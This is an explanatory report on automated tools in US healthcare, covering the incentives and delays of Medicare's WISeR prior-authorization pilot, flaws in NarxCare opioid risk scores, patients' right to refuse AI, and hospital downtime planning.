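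### How WISeR's contractors earn money

A contractor earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, it earns a share of the average cost of the service, with adjustments for quality, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The American Hospital Association put the share at 10% to 20%, HFMA reported. If a service costs $5,000 and the share is 15%, the contractor receives $750 when it refuses the request and the doctor gives up.

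CMS points out that a contractor gets no payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, that it bears the cost of every resubmission, and that CMS audits its decisions and can remove it from the program. These safeguards are real deterrents when doctors resubmit or appeal, but weaker ones when a doctor drops the request, as usually happens after Medicare Advantage denials. Low quality scores reduce payment by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records on WISeR. In the example, a contractor with poor scores would still earn at least $675 for the refusal. Audits and the threat of removal are therefore the main deterrents when a doctor drops the request.

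CMS could weaken the incentive to deny coverage by paying a fixed fee for each accurate decision, whether it was an approval or a denial. It already pays its regular claims contractors the cost of their reviews instead of a share of the savings.

### Early results

Use of the targeted services fell quickly. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a comparison of health records in the six states with those elsewhere. Over the first six months, steroid injections for back pain were 15% below the level expected from trends in other states, and other targeted services were about 20% below. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that the program caused the drop.

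The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Confusion over the new process may have caused part of the early drop, and doctors may later have learned what paperwork the contractors would accept. Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, asked in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) whether the extra work was worth what might be "relatively little change in who gets care". The study could not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. That would require reviewing a sample of the patients who went without them.

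The contractors often missed their deadlines at first. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six between January and March, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, which was produced with an AI assistant. In February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the records EFF obtained.

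In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This at least put the cost of the delay on Medicare instead of on patients, but doctors in Ohio still complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer while patients were in pain. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association in April that procedures they had once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. These complaints come from people who dislike the program, but CMS's own letters confirm the delays.

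There is less evidence on wrong refusals. According to EFF's records, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS told Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions. EFF said in its lawsuit, citing The Washington Post, that contractors in Texas approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after a person had reviewed them (Healthcare Dive). If so, more than half of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later. This suggests that human review mattered, although doctors may also have sent better records the second time.

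In its lawsuit, EFF compared the 62% approval rate with Medicare Advantage's 92%. That comparison is unfair to WISeR, which covers only services that CMS selected for suspected waste. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs are more similar. They refused 22.9% of requests in 2024, while Texas contractors still had not approved 16% after review.

### WISeR's future

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR substantially affects the rights of patients and doctors, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that Democrats used that decision to seek a repeal, which the Senate defeated along party lines in July. Hanson noted that in June a Republican-led House committee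 had approved a ban on funding the program, but that Congress left the ban out of a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11, 2026.

CMS has postponed adding two services to WISeR, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, because the program was not ready for them, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. But a June 2025 planning document that EFF released lists care that is more urgent, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances, which CMS might add in later years. WISeR currently allows two days for an urgent decision, which is far too long for someone who needs an air ambulance.

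## Automated tools in patient care

In July 2020 a graduate student in Michigan went to a hospital in severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Staff gave her opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. A few days later they stopped, and a staff member told her that some scores in her chart were very high. In a 2021 article for Wired, the journalist Maia Szalavitz called the patient Kathryn and traced the scores to NarxCare, software that summarizes a person's prescriptions for addictive drugs. The software had counted drugs prescribed for Kathryn's dog as hers. According to the White House, doctors were afraid to override the software even after Kathryn had found the explanation.

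Kathryn lost the treatment itself and had no formal way to appeal, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to pay usually has a right of appeal.

### How prescriptions become scores

Every state now has a prescription drug monitoring program or is setting one up. Pharmacies report to the program's database each time they dispense an opioid, sedative or other controlled drug. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes how the company's software turns those records into four scores from 000 to 999. Three are Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and the fourth is the Overdose Risk Score.

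A Narx Score depends on how many prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used, the doses, and the number of days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. The software calculates it in four steps:

1. It measures each of these over the past two months, six months, year and two years.
2. It ranks each result from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state's database, then averages the four periods.
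3. It takes a weighted average of the ranks, in which doses count for half.
4. It adds the number of active prescriptions as a third digit.

In the manual's example, the patient's average ranks are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps:

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

With two active prescriptions, the score is 632.

The manual's sample tables also suggest how much a pet's prescriptions can raise its owner's score. Suppose a woman uses one doctor and one pharmacy, and her dog's opioids come from a vet and a second pharmacy. The extra prescriber and pharmacy would add about 30 points if they appeared in all four periods. If the dog's prescriptions overlapped with hers as much as those in the manual's example, they would add about 140 more, before the software counted the dog's doses.

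The Overdose Risk Score compares a patient with people who died of an accidental overdose. Bamboo Health fitted a statistical formula to the records of more than 5,000 such people and 500,000 other patients. Past treatment with medication for opioid addiction has the most weight, at 30%, followed by the number of high-risk prescriptions (19%), being male (16%) and the number of pharmacies used (10%). In the manual's example, a 56-year-old man scores 320 after a single testosterone prescription because of his age and sex. *About NarxCare*, an information sheet from the Florida Department of Health, tells patients that the scores treat everyone's data the same regardless of age or sex, which is incorrect for the Overdose Risk Score.

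*Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that NarxCare also draws on criminal records and histories of sexual trauma. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever contained such data, and neither is among the ten inputs listed in the manual.

### Why doctors follow the scores

More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors and pharmacists often see its scores in a patient's electronic record, but patients cannot see them.

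The company tells doctors never to refuse medication because of NarxCare alone, but some apparently do. Elizabeth Amirault, who was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, said a nurse practitioner in Indiana told her in 2022, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had several painful conditions and had seen many doctors for them, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*.

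Doctors have reason to be cautious. Most states require them to check the database before prescribing, and the Drug Enforcement Administration searches the same data for doctors who prescribe too much. Doctors it suspects can lose the right to prescribe controlled drugs, or go to prison. Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, had his office raided in 2016 and his license suspended a year later. A jury acquitted him of all charges in 2023, while he was still trying to get his license back. Pompy believes that data systems had flagged him.

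In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court made it harder to convict doctors by requiring prosecutors to prove that a doctor knew a prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. But the prospect of an acquittal after seven years does little to reassure a doctor deciding whether to trust a patient. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score risks taking the blame alone, as does a judge who releases someone against an algorithm's recommendation.

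### Correcting a prescription record

States commonly file a pet's prescription under its owner's name and date of birth. North Carolina uses a species code to tell the pet's prescriptions from the owner's, with 01 for a human and 02 for an animal, according to the state's health department (NCDHHS). An error in that code can therefore add a pet's prescriptions to its owner's medication history.

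Even correctly coded animal prescriptions may appear in a patient's record. The Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state excludes them from the risk scores but includes them in the summary totals of prescribers, prescriptions and pharmacies. A doctor who looked only at the totals could think the patient had been collecting drugs from several sources.

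A patient who suspects a mistake has to:

1. Ask the state program for a copy of the records. The rules for this differ by state.
2. Find the wrong entry and the pharmacy or vet that submitted it.
3. Get that pharmacy or vet to send a corrected record.
4. Ask the doctor to run the report again and reconsider.

The third step depends on the dispenser, a business that may have little interest in the problem. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Report of Suspected Errors in WI ePDMP Data* (2024) warns that only the dispenser can correct an entry and that the state will not modify it "under any circumstances". The Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program's *Patient Prescription Correction Request* (2015) offers more help, since the state contacts the pharmacy for the patient. Neither form sets a deadline for the correction.

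A hospital patient cannot wait for this. The fastest remedy is for the doctor to open the list of individual prescriptions, where Minnesota marks each animal's entry with an icon and the animal's name. That takes a minute, but it works only if the doctor is willing to act on it.

A patient whose records are accurate has even less recourse. The Florida sheet tells people who think their scores are wrong that the formula is the same for everyone, and that they should contact the state if the underlying data are wrong. It gives them no way to contest the score itself, for example by explaining that their cancer treatment involved five specialists.

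### How well the scores predict harm

Bamboo Health (2021) announced that a federally funded study had found NarxCare effective as an initial screening tool. The study, by Gerald Cochran and colleagues, compared Narx Scores in Ohio and Indiana with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. It reported a false positive rate of 17%, a false negative rate of 13% and only modest overall agreement. People who had severe pain or were disabled, retired or widowed were more likely to have misleadingly high scores. Because the questionnaire measures drug use, the study could not show whether the scores predict overdoses.

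Bamboo Health tested the Overdose Risk Score on deaths in a second state and reported a precision of 73%, meaning that 73% of the people the score flagged had died of an overdose. This is inconsistent with the other numbers in the manual. The test covered about 400 people who died and 32,000 who did not. The score reportedly flagged 75% of the people who died and cleared 73% of those who did not. It must therefore have flagged about 300 people who died and 8,640 who did not, which is a precision of only about 3%.

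The 73% figure would be right if half of the patients had died, and the company may have calculated it that way. Among ordinary patients, precision is probably even lower than 3%, because the United States had about one overdose death for every 3,100 people in 2021.

The second state's results also raise doubts about what a high score means. The table shows the odds of an overdose death relative to those of people who scored below 200.

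| Overdose Risk Score | Original data | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 299 | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 300 to 399 | 14 times | 3.8 times |
| 400 to 499 | 64 times | 4.7 times |
| 500 or more | 182 to 841 times | 4.8 times |

Risk rose steeply with the score in the original data, but in the second state people who scored over 500 were in barely more danger than those who scored 250. Bamboo Health points out that few people in the second state had high scores, but even the top of the margin of error for that group was only 8.7 times. The second set of deaths was also more recent, from 2017 to 2023, when illegal fentanyl was killing many people whose prescriptions would have shown little sign of danger.

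Independent researchers have tried to rebuild the score from the company's documents. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) got precision between 1% and 32%, far below the roughly 75% that Bamboo Health had reported. They suggested the company might use undisclosed data or methods. A simpler explanation is the base rate. About 1% of patients in one dataset had the predicted outcome, addiction treatment, and about 11% in the other had opioid-related harm. A score that flagged 75% of patients with the outcome and did not flag 73% of the rest would have a precision of about 3% in the first dataset and 26% in the second.

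McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as much as simpler warning signs. A score this weak could still help patients if doctors used it well, but nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses or led doctors to withhold treatment from people who needed it.

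The Veterans Health Administration did test its own tool, STORM, which it developed using data from 1.1 million patients. When STORM marks someone as high-risk, a team reviews the case and considers ways to make treatment safer. In a randomized trial published in 2023, Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues found that patients whose hospitals had to review them had about 22% lower odds of dying over the following four months. STORM is less accurate for veterans who are older, female or not white. But its flag leads to a review, which is a much safer use of a weak prediction than refusing a prescription.

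### What a patient can turn off

Some tools work on one patient at a time and are easy to refuse. Many doctors now use software that records their conversations with patients and drafts their notes. If a patient objects, the doctor can turn it off and type the notes instead. The visit may take longer, and the doctor may spend more of it looking at a screen, but the patient's care does not otherwise depend on the tool.

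Other tools are built into a hospital's routine operations. A triage score ranks everyone in the emergency department, so a patient who refuses one still needs a place in the queue. Putting her last would penalize her heavily for refusing, so a nurse would have to judge her urgency without the score and place her accordingly. Image-reading software can be harder to avoid, because it may be built into the scanner or may already have set the order in which a radiologist reads scans. The hospital can promise that a radiologist will read the scan without seeing the software's findings, but it may not be able to promise that no software was involved.

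NarxCare is somewhere in between. A patient usually cannot stop a doctor from checking the state database, because the law requires the check, but the doctor can read the prescriptions and ignore the scores.

Patients have few legal rights to refuse automated tools in their care. Law Centre for Health and Life's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject* (2024), presenting an article by Hannah van Kolfschooten, notes that refusing automated medical decisions is not among patients' traditional rights. The European ban on decisions by software alone might help when a doctor follows a score almost automatically, as lenders did in the SCHUFA case. It is less likely to apply when the doctor also examines the patient.

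American states have mostly required disclosure:

- California has since January 2025 required clinics to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI wrote, and to explain how to reach a person. The rule does not apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.
- Texas has since January 2026 required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. In an emergency they can do so afterwards.
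- Illinois has since August 2025 required therapists to get written consent before they use AI to help with sessions they record or transcribe.

Only the Illinois rule lets a patient refuse the use of an automated tool. In California, a patient can contact a person about a message, but the clinic can still use the software to diagnose her.

Surveys suggest that people would use a right to refuse selectively. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023) reported that 65% would still want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but only 31% would want it to help decide how much pain medication they got after surgery. In a 2023 study by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, 53% of participants chose a human doctor over an AI clinic for a diagnosis. These answers are hypothetical and predate much of the recent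 progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to how many patients would refuse today. But they suggest that a single yes-or-no consent form for all AI would suit most people badly.

### The argument for a right to refuse

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the best-known case for letting patients refuse, giving three reasons in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*.

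Their first reason is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A man with prostate cancer may have to weigh a longer life against incontinence, and his preference may only become clear as he talks it over. If software has already ranked the treatments, it may have made that trade-off for him. The second reason is that AI systems can be biased and hard to explain, so a patient may not be able to tell whether a system works for someone like her. The third is that a patient can rationally worry about AI's long-term effects on healthcare and not want to contribute to them.

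The third reason has drawn the most direct criticism. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects defending it by appeal to the patient's rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This is a good objection. Hospitals let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds without deciding whether the religion is reasonable, and patients should not need a better argument to refuse software.

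Staff time is a harder problem, because someone has to do the work the AI would have done. If a radiologist needs ten extra minutes to read a scan without software and 30 patients a day refuse it, the hospital loses five hours of a radiologist's work each day, and other patients wait longer. A hospital could reasonably let patients refuse AI in planned care and limit that right in an emergency or when staff are short.

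The philosophers Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, also argued that patients should be able to have an AI-supported diagnosis checked, though not necessarily by a physician. A second AI system could do this cheaply, but it might make the same mistake if both systems were trained on similar records. Holm (2024), in *AI threat to autonomy*, still listed "human only" care among the rights patients may need, along with a right to contest the result.

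Ploug later led a commentary that stressed how much patients' views differ on accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. These differences make the choice more personal and mean patients need to know how much accuracy they would give up.

### When the human alternative is less accurate

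Patients who opt out of automated tools might give up a lot of accuracy. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science, also presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that compared its AI system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

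If the emergency results held for real patients, 1,000 people who insisted on a physician alone would get 330 fewer correct diagnoses than 1,000 people diagnosed by the AI. This gap would exist even if opting out were free and immediate. The hospital could not close it by adding staff, so its main duty would be to explain it.

In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient the risks of refusing a recommended test. The patient had put off a Pap smear, apparently without knowing the risks, and died of cervical cancer. A doctor whose patient refuses AI should likewise explain how often diagnoses made with AI and by a human alone are correct for people with similar symptoms, what the human alternative would involve, and that the patient can change her mind.

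Nobody can currently get those numbers from the Microsoft study. Simulated patients do not forget symptoms, hide their drinking or look much sicker than their test results suggest. The journal deliberately selects unusual cases, but many people who see a doctor have a minor illness or none. A system that was excellent at finding rare diseases might therefore also send healthy people for unnecessary tests. A generalist would normally call a specialist about a baffling patient. Most patients who accept AI will get a doctor who uses it, and that doctor's accuracy could differ from that of a doctor or an AI system working alone.

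The risk of refusing therefore has to be measured in trials on real patients, although the physicians still scored poorly and the gap is too large to dismiss. Sweden's MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, tested breast screening with software that assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without it. A woman who refused the software would therefore have about a 1 in 700 chance of missing a cancer that it would have helped to find. A doctor can explain that risk in one sentence, and women would differ on whether to accept it.

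In Kathryn's case, by contrast, the human alternative, a doctor reading a list of prescriptions, would have been more accurate than the score. A hospital therefore needs to know whether each tool is more accurate than its human alternative before it can advise anyone about refusing it.

### When hospital systems go down

A hospital that loses its computers has to give every patient the human alternative at once. Staff switch to a downtime procedure, which typically works like this:

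1. Nurses and doctors take out printed forms for orders, notes and vital signs, and look up recent medication lists on a backup computer that does not depend on the network.
2. Pharmacists check allergies, doses and drug interactions by hand, because the ordering software no longer gives warnings.
3. A second nurse confirms the patient and the drug before high-risk doses, in place of a barcode scan.
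4. Messengers or phone calls carry urgent laboratory results.
5. After the system returns, staff enter the paper records and check for missed doses and results.

If a hospital relies on a score to spot patients who are getting worse, it also needs a paper chart with thresholds at which a nurse must call a doctor.

Many hospitals are not ready to work without their record systems. In a 2018 study, Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports about record-system downtime. In 46% of them, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one. Almost half of the reports concerned laboratory orders and results. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them to prepare to work without critical technology for four weeks or longer. A drill that lasted through a night shift and a handover would test this better than an hour's drill on a quiet afternoon,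 because staff would have to find and read each other's handwritten notes.

In June 2024, a criminal cyberattack caused a long outage at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

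*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Hannah Neprash and colleagues, estimates that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Normally, about three in 100 Medicare patients admitted to a hospital die there. Among those already in a hospital when an attack began, the figure rose to about four in 100. The study cannot identify which of the patients who died would have lived without an attack, and it measures the effect of losing all of a hospital's computers, not AI in particular.

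A cyberattack on one hospital can also disrupt care at hospitals nearby. During a 2021 attack on a San Diego hospital system, Christian Dameff and colleagues found that the median wait at two neighboring emergency departments rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. A hospital's downtime plan should therefore cover attacks on neighboring hospitals.

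Paper forms are of little use if staff can no longer do the work without software. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced and had used AI for only a few months. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

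A hospital can guard against this by having doctors regularly read some scans or perform some procedures without AI, then checking the results with the software so that patients lose nothing. Treating patients who refuse AI would provide some of that practice.
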